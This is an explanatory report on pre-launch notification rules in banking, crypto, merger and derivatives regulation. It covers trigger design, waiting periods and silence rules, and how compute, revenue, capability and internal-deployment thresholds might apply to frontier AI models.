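# Pre-launch notification rules for new financial and technology products, and their use for frontier AI

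## What a pre-launch notification is and what it is for

A pre-launch notification is a filing that a firm must give a regulator before it offers a new or changed product. The shortest filings give only the product's name and launch date. Longer ones also describe the safeguards, how the firm will monitor the product and what it will do if something goes wrong. Regulators of banking, derivatives, medical devices and chemicals use such filings. For an AI model, the filing is also called a pre-release notice.

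The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Electronic Operations* (1998) is a short example of a pre-launch notification rule. The office supervised American savings associations, which are banks that specialise in deposits and home loans. From 1999 it required them to file a notice at least 30 days before opening a "transactional" website, one where a customer could check a balance, pay a bill or apply for a loan. The notice had to describe the site, give the date it would go live and name a contact who knew its operation and security. The office supplied sample wording of four short sentences.

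A regional office then read the notice and could ask questions. Once the association had answered them and the 30 days had run out, it could open the site without anyone's permission. But if the office raised a concern within the 30 days, it could demand more information or extra precautions, restrict what the site did, or forbid the site altogether.

Most notification rules have a trigger, a waiting period and a silence rule. The trigger is the test for whether a firm must notify the regulator of a launch. For the savings associations, it was opening a transactional site or turning a site that only advertised into a transactional one. The waiting period is the time after filing during which the firm may not launch. The silence rule determines what happens if the regulator has not answered by the end of that period. In that case, the savings associations could go ahead.

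### From bare notice to licence

Regulators attach very different consequences to filings that look much the same. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes permits as a continuum between exemption, where an activity goes unregulated, and outright prohibition. Notification rules fall on the same continuum. To see how each rule would affect a launch date, suppose a bank has built a phone app for paying friends and shops and wants to open it to customers on Monday 1 June.

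Under a *bare notice* rule, the bank must inform the regulator but need not wait before launching. It can file on a Friday and launch the app the following Monday, which leaves the regulator no time to act before customers are using it.

A *notice with a waiting period* gives the regulator time to look at a product before it launches. If the period is 30 days, a bank that plans to open an app on 1 June must file by 2 May, and filing on 20 May moves the opening to 19 June. The bank does not need approval, so a backlog at the regulator does not delay the app.

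Under *self-certification*, a firm declares that its product meets the rules and may then launch it unless the regulator steps in. American derivatives exchanges usually list new contracts this way. Their regulator, the CFTC (2024), lets an exchange that certifies a contract before 8:15 a.m. on one business day start trading it on the next. On those terms, the bank could file early on Friday 29 May and keep its launch date. Self-certification can therefore delay a launch less than a 30-day notice does. It ranks higher here because the bank formally declares that the app is lawful, as well as describing it.

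Some regimes make the firm wait for a *non-objection*, a regulator's statement that it does not oppose the launch. The app then cannot open until the regulator's letter arrives, so 1 June is only an estimated launch date. Sending the letter does not mean that the regulator vouches for the app.

With *prior approval*, the bank may not launch until the regulator approves, and it normally has to show first that the app meets some standard. A request for more evidence can add months. Much also depends on whether approval is automatic if the regulator misses its deadline. Under European Union law on services, an authorisation counts as granted if the authority does not respond in time, though member states may reverse that default for overriding reasons of public interest. Where such a default applies, the bank at least knows the latest date for a decision.

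The last type is a *licence of the firm itself*, which applies to the company and not to the product. A new company with an identical app cannot launch until it holds the licence. An established bank whose licence already covers payments may be able to launch on 1 June with no further filing, so licensing can be the strictest control for new firms and the lightest for firms that already hold a licence. The term is broader in US federal law. ACUS notes that the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of "license" also includes approvals, registrations and charters.

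A rule's name does not always show its effect. The savings associations' rule was a notice rule, yet a regional office could turn it into a ban. In April 2022 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, began to require banks under its supervision that wanted to handle crypto-assets to show that they had assessed the risks and to get its approval first. *FDIC Streamlines Process for Cryptocurrency Activities by Banks It Regulates* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the activities stayed lawful throughout, but that the approval process became in practice an "insurmountable impediment" to them. The firm bases this on supervisory correspondence that the FDIC released. The FDIC withdrew the requirement in March 2025.

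### Why regulators ask before launch

The simplest reason to require notification is that the firm knows more than the regulator, which cannot inspect a product it has not heard of. In September 1998, for example, the US Treasury's inspector general was still suggesting that the Office of Thrift Supervision compile a complete list of the savings associations offering online banking. The office also expected the notices to reveal industry-wide trends that no single association could see, and to help it write better guidance.

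Timing also matters because a bank can refund a wrong fee but cannot take back account details that thieves have copied. The Office of Thrift Supervision worried about hackers getting through firewalls, and argued that the internet added risks of its own through its speed, its anonymity and the number of people who could reach a system. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006) makes timing part of the legal test for requiring authorisation, which is stricter than notification. A member state may require authorisation for a service only if no less restrictive measure would do, in particular because inspection afterwards "would take place too late to be genuinely effective".

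A filing also records who promised what. Suppose the bank writes in its notice that the app will block any transfer above a set limit until the customer confirms it by phone, and a fraud later shows that it did not. The regulator can then point to a dated document with a named contact instead of relying on what someone remembers saying in a meeting, even if it had not read the notice before the fraud.

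The strength of these reasons depends on how well it works to let firms launch and then make them pay for any harm. The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits the payment app because its customers know whose app it is, their losses are mostly countable, and a bank can usually pay. It works badly for a product whose victims cannot trace the cause, or whose worst case would bankrupt its maker.

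In Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), regulation alone fails because the regulator does not know enough about the risk. A firm's better knowledge is therefore a good reason to make it hand over information, but a weaker reason to give a less informed regulator a veto. Shavell concludes that society generally does best by using liability and regulation together.

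Firms can also benefit from an early check. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) start from the observation that courts make mistakes, so a careful firm may still lose a lawsuit and may therefore decline to launch something useful. Meeting a safety standard beforehand can reduce that risk if compliance limits the firm's later liability. In some of their cases compliance should rule out liability altogether, and in others it should only reduce the penalty. A notice that leaves the firm's liability unchanged does not reduce this risk.

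Objections to pre-launch notification are mostly about delay and cost, and savings associations raised them early. The Office of Thrift Supervision received nine letters on its proposal, and four complained of a competitive disadvantage because other banking regulators required no such notice. One commenter pointed out that a firm has already paid for the website by the time it files, so a late objection wastes the money. Another predicted that regional offices would apply different standards to sites that served the whole country. Commenters also proposed cutting the wait to 10 days or letting associations report within 30 days after opening a site. The office kept the 30-day advance notice, called the burden minimal, and advised anyone worried about wasted spending to consult it before building. That answer is fair for a four-sentence notice, but it would be much less convincing for the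 FDIC's crypto regime, where the firm had to prove its case and the regulator had no pressing reason to reply.

### The ordinary alternative, and why most products need no filing

Most new products reach customers without any of this. According to Mayer Brown, American banks rarely have to prove that their controls are adequate before they start an activity; examiners check how they manage it as they go. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, sets out its expectations in *New, Modified, or Expanded Bank Products and Services* (2017). A bank should research the risks and applicable law, test its systems, limit its exposure, compare results with projections and have an exit strategy in case the product disappoints. Management should discuss its plans with the supervisor beforehand, particularly if they depart substantially from the existing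 business. The bulletin prescribes no form or waiting period, so a national bank with the payment app could probably keep its 1 June date after talking to its examiner. The bank would still do the work that goes into a long filing, but would keep it in its own files until an examiner asked for it.

ACUS recommends case-by-case review where an activity's effects are large or vary considerably from one instance to the next, and where the agency needs detailed information or must watch closely. Where effects are small and similar, an agency can approve a whole category in advance, so that firms can proceed without individual review. A general permission takes staff time to design but little to run, while individual review takes staff time for every applicant. Requiring a notice for every new savings account, for example, would use most of that time on routine products.

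Even in 1998, the Office of Thrift Supervision asked for notices only about transactional websites. It did not want a new notice when an association expanded a site it had already reported, because the office already knew where to look. It also said that it might drop the requirement once the technology matured. The OCC later inherited the rule and repealed it, agreeing with commenters that the notice was "no longer necessary". The OCC announced the repeal in *Economic Growth and Regulatory Paperwork Reduction Act of 1996* (2017), and it took effect on 1 April 2017, a little over eighteen years after the requirement began.

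### Frontier models and why the question arises for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. Its developer trains it by using computers to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on huge amounts of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

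Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators like it because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Compute does not measure what a model can do, so developers and governments also run capability evaluations, which test a model's abilities, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattack or biology. For example, an evaluator might test whether the model can find a security hole in widely used software and use it to break in.

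The results inform the decision whether and how to release the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists options including gradual release, access for selected users only, and hosted access, in which people use the model over the internet while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. In 2026 Anthropic gradually released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), the company first gave it to a few dozen trusted organisations in April, and in June offered the public a version with added safeguards. Within days it cut off access to the strongest public version after a directive from the US Commerce Department. It could do that because the model was hosted. If it had published the weights, people could have kept running the model on their own computers.

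A payment app launches on one day, but an AI model passes through several stages that a regulator might care about. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers government approval for training, the release of weights, and access through a programming interface. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, can start well before any public release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. They want developers to disclose such a model's capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. A notification rule that applies only at public launch would miss the period of internal use before it.

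The general reasons for asking for information before launch apply to frontier AI models with some force. Only the developer has run the tests, and published weights cannot be recalled. A cyberattack that a model helped to carry out may be hard to trace to that model, and the damage could exceed what its developer can pay. Shavell expects liability to work poorly under these conditions. The objection that regulators know too little applies with equal force, since a regulator that cannot judge an evaluation will not improve a release by delaying it. One response is to start with light requirements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path on which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval.

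On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review of the most cyber-capable models before release. Agencies may not use the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December Congress had three serious bills before it that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which the article describes as formalising what the administration already does. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts review before release as reasonable in principle. But she objects that the government has published neither the threshold nor the timetable, so a developer cannot tell whether it is giving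 notice or asking permission.

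## Deciding which launches must be notified

A firm can obey a notification rule only if it can tell which of its launches the rule covers. The Office of Thrift Supervision's rule was easy to apply because a website either let customers pay bills or did not. Most products are harder to classify. A drafter can describe the launches of concern in words, which leaves each firm to judge whether its product fits. Alternatively, the drafter can set a threshold on something measurable, such as the size of a deal or the computing power used to train a model.

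### A trigger in words: New York's virtual currency rule

A firm needs a state licence to run a virtual currency business, such as a bitcoin exchange, in New York. Even with the licence, it needs permission for some launches. Section 200.10 in Title 23 of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Material change to business*, requires written approval from the superintendent of financial services before the firm introduces a "materially new" product, service or activity, or materially changes an existing one, if the plan involves New York or its residents. This is prior approval, so a lot depends on the word "materially". Under the section, a launch may be material where:

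- it may raise a legal or regulatory issue about whether the firm is allowed to offer the product at all;
- it may raise operational concerns, or concerns about "safety and soundness", which is the supervisors' phrase for whether a firm is stable and well run; or
- it changes an existing product in a way that may make it materially different from the one in the firm's licence application.

Suppose an exchange told New York in its application that customers would buy and sell bitcoin, and it now wants to lend out customers' coins and pay them interest. The legal test applies because lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether such an account is a security. If the exchange moves all its customers' coins to new storage software, the operational test applies, even though customers see no difference.

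Comparing a product with the licence application matters most when the product changes gradually. An exchange might add a few coins one month, change its fees the next and introduce automatic trading in the spring. Each step looks small, but the rule compares the product with the original application, so the differences add up until the firm has to file. If the rule instead said "materially different from the previous version", the exchange could end up with a completely different business without ever filing.

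The weakness of this trigger is the word "may", which sets a very low threshold. A firm must file if it concludes that someone could question whether its product is lawful or safe, and almost any new financial product could raise some operational concern. A cautious firm will therefore file for nearly everything, while a careless firm that has never looked for legal problems may honestly believe there are none. The trigger depends on the firm's own diligence, which is one of the things the regulator wants to check.

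Filing also takes a fair amount of work, because the firm must submit a written plan with a detailed description of its operations, its compliance policies and the effect on its overall business, plus anything else the superintendent requests. A firm unsure whether a launch is material may take the easier step of asking the Department of Financial Services before going ahead. This is sensible, but it only helps a firm that already has doubts. The section sets no deadline for the answer and does not guarantee that the firm can rely on it later.

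### What happened when a numeric threshold moved

With a numeric trigger, a firm rarely needs to ask whether it must notify a launch. But the number may be a poor guide to harm, or firms may change their plans to suit it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from American merger law, though it concerns mergers rather than products.

For decades, rival American firms could merge quietly and hope that their businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time officials found out. Congress responded in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which required merging firms to notify the antitrust agencies beforehand (Microeconomic Insights, *How to Get Away with Merger*). The agencies have limited resources (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, 2021), so the duty applies only above a dollar threshold.

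In 2001 that threshold rose abruptly to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70%. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) gives the old threshold as $10 million in assets, while a later study, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, gives it as $15 million.

In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change as a natural experiment, comparing deals that needed a notice only before 2001 with deals large enough to need one both before and after. A boom or a recession should affect both groups, so a change in the newly exempt group alone probably comes from the exemption. He also separated mergers between competitors from other mergers, because firms that do not compete have much less to fear from an antitrust agency.

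Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all the rise to firms responding to the weaker scrutiny. According to the American Economic Association, the change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output over the next ten years. Exempt deals of all kinds probably consolidated more than $400 billion over the whole period he studied.

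These figures show that firms merged more, but not that customers paid more, a criticism Stapp (2019) makes in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* while accepting the research design. Evidence on the effects is mixed. Microeconomic Insights reports that in kidney dialysis, where clinics compete locally, exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought benefits of roughly $2 billion. Hospital prices also rose on average after mergers, but researchers found no evidence that the rise differed between mergers reported under the Act and those that were not.

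It is uncertain how much of this applies to product launches. An antitrust agency can go to court to stop a merger it has been notified of, but a regulator that is only notified of a product may have no such power. If firms respond to launch rules as they did to merger rules, though, some will drop their worst plans rather than file them, so a regulator cannot tell whether a trigger is working by counting the bad filings it receives. The dialysis case also shows that size can be a poor measure of harm, since a merger of two small clinics can leave a town with no choice of clinic.

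### Compute and revenue thresholds for AI models

Legislators have mostly used a numerical threshold for AI as well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US bills often set a high threshold for training compute. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's 10^26. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Californian count includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and other modifications. Without that provision, a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping just short of it, declaring the model finished and then resuming training.

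California also uses a revenue threshold. A "large developer", with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates', has fuller duties than one that only passes the compute threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had earlier proposed $100 million, to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford the paperwork, but it reveals almost nothing about any particular model. A well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers is under the threshold. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose sales rise sharply in January does not become a large developer until the following year.

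Recent disclosures show that training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far less (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capability, and that people tend to overestimate Anthropic's training compute (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

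Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were therefore probably not frontier models under California's definition, although Anthropic was one of the world's leading developers. California's inclusion of fine-tuning does not seem to change this. The LessWrong user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) points to McCandlish's clarification that the figure already covers training after the main run.

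One reply to that post, by Vladimir Nesov, is more favourable to the compute threshold. He notes that "most" does not rule out that the largest Claude models used more than 10^26 operations, and guesses that they did. If he is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer in California, and its strongest models are still covered. That may be enough for a rule aimed only at the very top model, but not for one meant to cover every model with a dangerous ability, because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Nesov supposes that one of the largest models, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since are about three times as efficient. A developer could then train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, which California's definition would not cover because it includes only models that used more than that.

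The research group Epoch AI describes the same process in general terms, explaining that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes looser every year without a legislative vote, whereas loosening the merger threshold in 2001 required one. The Federal Trade Commission updates its dollar threshold annually. California's process is slower: the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on redefining who is covered (Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Lowering the compute threshold would restore some coverage, but it would also bring in older and weaker models that used a lot of compute inefficiently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing its law.

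The EU's threshold is less exposed to this problem for now, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is under the Californian threshold but at five times the European one. It is not clear from Kaplan's statement how many Claude models fall between the two. Outsiders' estimates have been poor, so a regulator that uses a compute trigger has to rely on the developer's count.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its main training run and before any fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should compare their models on this measure. Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. Pachocki offered it as a shared measure for pacing AI development, not as a notification trigger, but as a trigger it would have one advantage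 over compute. Because it measures the result of training, a better model would still score lower even if a more efficient method let developers train it with less compute.

Kaplan objects that later training can greatly raise capability without changing pretraining loss. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an internal Anthropic capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule requiring a filing for any model with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable o3.

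### Capability and internal use

One remedy is to base the trigger on capability evaluations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical knowledge make and use a biological weapon. To test for this ability, a developer can ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how well the two groups do.

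A capability trigger depends on something that, unlike compute, is unknown until the developer has built and tested the model. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, so a model tested half-heartedly may never reach the threshold. A regulator can reduce that problem by doing the testing itself, as the National Security Agency does under the federal review of June 2026, though the agency keeps its cyber threshold classified.

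Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% honestly. A threshold of 85% set in 2020 would have picked out a remarkable model in 2023 but an ordinary one in 2025, and a threshold of 95% would never have applied to anyone. A law with a capability trigger therefore needs to give someone the authority to replace the test.

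The last possible trigger is internal deployment. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A rule tied to public release would not yet have required a filing for any of the three. Kaplan favours a delay before developers use a new frontier model to build its successor, along with capability tests and outside auditors.

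California already requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go further, including independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would also have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AIs doing AI research. The plan is not yet law. Wiblin supports it in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, but warns that the drafters must define AI research so that companies cannot escape the rule by relabelling the work. "Deployment" needs an equally careful definition, because engineers run a model many times during training, and a rule that counted each run as a deployment would require a filing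 every day.

### One update under each trigger

Suppose a developer with $600 million in revenue releases a model in March that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Over the summer, the developer fine-tunes the model on programming tasks, using another 2 × 10^25 operations. Its engineers start using the update in August, and the company plans to release it in October. The update can break into a simulated company network, which the March model could not do.

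| Trigger | Is a filing due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 (California) | Yes | The two amounts add up to 1.1 × 10^26, so the update is a frontier model although the March model was not. |
| Compute above 10^25 (EU) | Depends on the rule for changes | The March model was already nine times over, so the update does not cross the threshold. |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | The answer would be the same for any launch by this company. |
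| Measured capability | Yes, if the developer repeats the test | Only the update can break into the network. |
| Internal deployment | Yes, in August | Engineers start using the update two months before its release. |
| New York's wording, applied to AI | Yes | The update may raise safety concerns, and it differs from the model in the original filing. |

Now suppose that the fine-tuning was more efficient and used only 5 × 10^24 operations. The total is then 9.5 × 10^25, so California's threshold doesn't require a filing, although the update can still break into the network. This is realistic. IT之家 reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

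If the developer had only made the March model more polite, it would still have to file under a revenue trigger but not under the capability trigger. Under New York's wording, it could probably launch without filing, or ask the regulator if it was unsure.

Judgement is needed again when a developer changes a model that is already over the compute threshold. California requires a large developer to publish a report before it deploys a "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to the National Law Review, and a compute threshold can't define "substantially". Medical-device makers face a similar question when they update their software.

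A drafter can also combine triggers, and a rule that requires both covers fewer cases than a rule that requires either. California reserves its fullest duties for developers over both the compute and the revenue thresholds, so a company under either one does not have them. Under a "compute or capability" rule, the developer of the efficient update would have to file because of the network test. But it would also have to run that test on every update, including the one that only made the model more polite.

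## Choosing what a filing does and how long the firm must wait

A rule that requires a filing before launch must also specify whether the firm can go ahead at once, after a wait, or only with permission. American derivatives law makes these choices easy to compare because one agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), uses several of them. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Exchanges that list derivatives file under Part 40 of the agency's regulations, cited here from eCFR's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* as of July 2026.

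### Four procedures at one agency

An exchange normally launches a contract by self-certification under section 40.2, which requires one business day's notice. The filing contains the contract's terms, the listing date, a statement that the contract complies with the law, and a "concise explanation and analysis" of why it does, backed by documents or data. The exchange also posts the filing on its website, except for anything it wants to keep confidential. The exchange must determine whether the contract is lawful, but trading can start without the CFTC's approval.

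Staff can ask for more evidence, but asking does not delay the launch. The CFTC can pause a listing only while it pursues a case against the exchange for false certification or considers a petition to change the contract's terms. The commissioners cannot delegate the decision to pause to staff.

An exchange that wants more certainty can ask for approval under section 40.3. It files much the same material, pays a fee and describes any agreements with other firms that the contract relies on. The CFTC then has 45 days, and can take up to 45 more if the contract raises novel or complex issues or the exchange answers questions slowly. If the CFTC does not act in time, the contract counts as approved. The exchange has to explain the contract, but the CFTC must approve it unless it finds a specific way in which the terms break the law.

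If an exchange asks the CFTC to approve a contract and the CFTC refuses, the refusal is presumptive evidence that the exchange cannot truthfully certify the same contract, so the exchange has probably lost the one-day certification route as well. An exchange can avoid some of the delay by certifying a contract first and asking for approval after trading has begun.

Section 40.6 covers changes to an exchange's rules, including the terms of contracts it already lists. These need ten business days' notice, so altering a contract usually takes longer than launching one. The longer wait makes some sense, since a change affects people who already hold the contract. The exchange's filing must mention any substantial objections from its board, members or traders that it did not accept. CFTC staff can suspend the change for 90 days if it is novel, complex, badly explained or possibly unlawful, and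 the public gets 30 of those days to comment. If the CFTC has not objected by the end of the 90 days, the change takes effect.

The wait is longer for more important changes. Exchanges report corrected typing errors in a weekly summary, and can make an emergency change first and file within 24 hours. For major farm products, an exchange needs approval before it materially changes a contract for a delivery month in which traders hold positions.

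The last procedure, the public-interest review in section 40.11, applies to *event contracts*, whose payout depends on whether something happens, such as a storm or a candidate's victory. A 2010 law lets the CFTC ban an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Section 40.11 reads like a flat ban on all five, but the CFTC treats the list only as grounds for a review, because the law says the agency "may" make such a finding. The review lasts 90 days from when the agency notifies the exchange. The burden here is on the agency, because it must find that the contract would harm the public interest.

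During the review, the CFTC must ask the exchange to suspend trading. The exchange can refuse, as the agency concedes in its June 2026 proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*. Section 40.11 requires an order by the ninetieth day but does not settle what happens if the agency misses that deadline.

### One contract on each calendar

Suppose an exchange wants to offer a contract that pays $1 if a certain team wins a football final on Sunday 19 July 2026. It files before 8:15 a.m. on Tuesday 2 June. The table shows what happens under each procedure. For comparison, it also includes a clearing house's notice, which is discussed below.

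| Procedure | If the CFTC does nothing | If the CFTC uses its extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification (40.2) | Trading starts on Wednesday 3 June. | The CFTC can pause the listing while it pursues a false-certification case, which has no fixed end. |
| Voluntary approval (40.3) | The contract counts as approved at the end of Friday 17 July. | The review runs to Monday 31 August. |
| Change to the contract's terms (40.6) | The change takes effect on Tuesday 16 June. | If staff suspend the change on 12 June, the review runs to Thursday 10 September. |
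| Public-interest review (40.11) | Trading continues from 3 June. | If the review starts on 10 June, the order is due by Tuesday 8 September. |
| Clearing house's advance notice (40.10) | The change can go ahead after Saturday 1 August. | The review runs to Wednesday 30 September, or later if the CFTC asks for more information. |

Voluntary approval would leave two days to trade before the final. If the CFTC took its extension, approval would come six weeks after the match. The deadline for an order in the public-interest review falls seven weeks after the contract pays out. Unless the exchange agrees to suspend trading, a ban issued at the deadline would affect only later contracts. A 90-day review would leave plenty of time to act on a contract for the next presidential election, which might trade for two years.

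In nearly every row, the exchange benefits if the agency doesn't respond, but the legal effect varies. Under section 40.3, the exchange has the CFTC's approval if 45 days pass without a response, whereas under section 40.2 it has only its own certification after one day, and the CFTC can still challenge the contract years later.

### How self-certification worked for event contracts

Exchanges have had the one-day route only since 2000, when Congress introduced self-certification. From 1974 until then, they had to get the CFTC's approval for every futures contract and show that it would not be contrary to the public interest. As part of this test, the agency required an "economic purpose", meaning that businesses could use the contract to reduce a risk or to discover a price.

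The CFTC says it never used the economic-purpose test to prohibit a futures contract, and it takes this as evidence that the test was of little use. That reading may be wrong, because the merger evidence suggests that firms drop their worst plans when they must file them, and exchanges may have done the same. Still, the test did not stop the agency from approving futures on share indices, consumer prices and the temperature in Atlanta.

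Even approval did not guarantee a launch. In March 2010 an exchange asked the CFTC to approve contracts on the opening-weekend box-office receipts of the film *Takers*. The CFTC approved them in June, after examining whether studios could manipulate the figures. A month later Congress removed box-office receipts from the agency's jurisdiction, and the contracts never traded.

The 2010 law also created the public-interest review. Between 2011 and mid-2026 the CFTC completed or began only three:

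- In 2012 it reviewed contracts that the exchange Nadex had certified on the presidential election and on which party would control each chamber of Congress. It banned them, reasoning that staking money on an election is gambling and therefore gaming, and that traders could not reasonably use the contracts to hedge.
- In December 2020 the exchange ErisX certified contracts on American football games, which it meant mainly for licensed bookmakers that wanted to offset their own risk. The CFTC began its review eight days later. ErisX withdrew on 22 March 2021, the day before the deadline, and a commissioner later disclosed that staff had drafted an order against it.
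- In June 2023 the exchange Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control Congress. The CFTC banned them that September, on the grounds that they involved gaming and that many states outlaw betting on elections.

Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal district court in Washington cancelled the ban, ruling that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. The court did not decide whether they harmed the public interest. The CFTC appealed but dropped the case in May 2025. The ruling came about fifteen months after Kalshi's filing, though the procedure nominally takes one business day.

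More time for review would not have saved the CFTC's order, because the case depended on the meaning of "gaming", which the agency had left undefined since 2011. In its June 2026 proposal, the agency also rejected part of its own reasoning in the Nadex case, where it had revived the economic-purpose test. A rule that lets an agency object to a filing therefore needs clear grounds for objection as well as a waiting period.

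Meanwhile the number of filings grew far beyond what three reviews could influence. According to the CFTC, exchanges historically listed about five event contracts a year. They listed more than 220 in 2021, and over 8,000 were trading in May 2026. On one of the largest exchanges, the daily average rose from about 1,600 contracts in April 2025 to 162,000 a year later. The two counts must use different units, presumably kinds of contract in the first and individual contracts in the second, but both rose steeply. The subjects now include Supreme Court decisions, video-game release dates and the discovery of planets around other stars.

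### Easing and tightening in 2026

At the start of June 2026, the CFTC began letting exchanges submit one set of documents for several closely related contracts instead of uploading identical copies for each. Markets Media's *CFTC Streamlines Product Self-Certification Process* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, who presented the change as a way to reduce burdens on exchanges and the agency.

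In late July the CFTC's market oversight staff warned about exchanges filing broad, template-style certifications that combined many possible contracts in one document. According to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026), the staff objected that they could not tell from such a filing whether the exchange had properly examined each contract, including how it would settle and where the data would come from.

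The two announcements are compatible, but an exchange could easily have misread the first. In June the agency stopped asking for the same document many times, and in July it objected to exchanges using one document for contracts that needed separate analysis. An exchange could reasonably file a single set of documents for contracts on the highest temperature in ten cities that all used the same weather service and formula. A filing for "any statistic from any basketball game" would be a template. Similarly, Part 40 lets an exchange that certifies swaps as a class leave out the written analysis only if the price source and formula match those of a contract the CFTC has already received.

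In its 2024 amendments to Part 40, before the boom in event contracts, the CFTC noted a trend of certifications with too little information about the underlying commodity, particularly for new commodities such as rare earth metals.

National Law Review's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes two orders that the CFTC issued in late October, after its July warning. Each paused a self-certified sports listing while the agency decided whether the certification was false. The first concerned a single filing that covered a wide range of basketball statistics, from a team's total points to which player would be first to record a particular statistic. The CFTC thought these carried different risks of manipulation and asked the exchange to refile the contracts separately or in smaller groups. The second concerned a weekly contract on whether any professional football game would end with a historically rare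 score. The agency doubted that the result had enough economic consequence for the contract to count as a swap.

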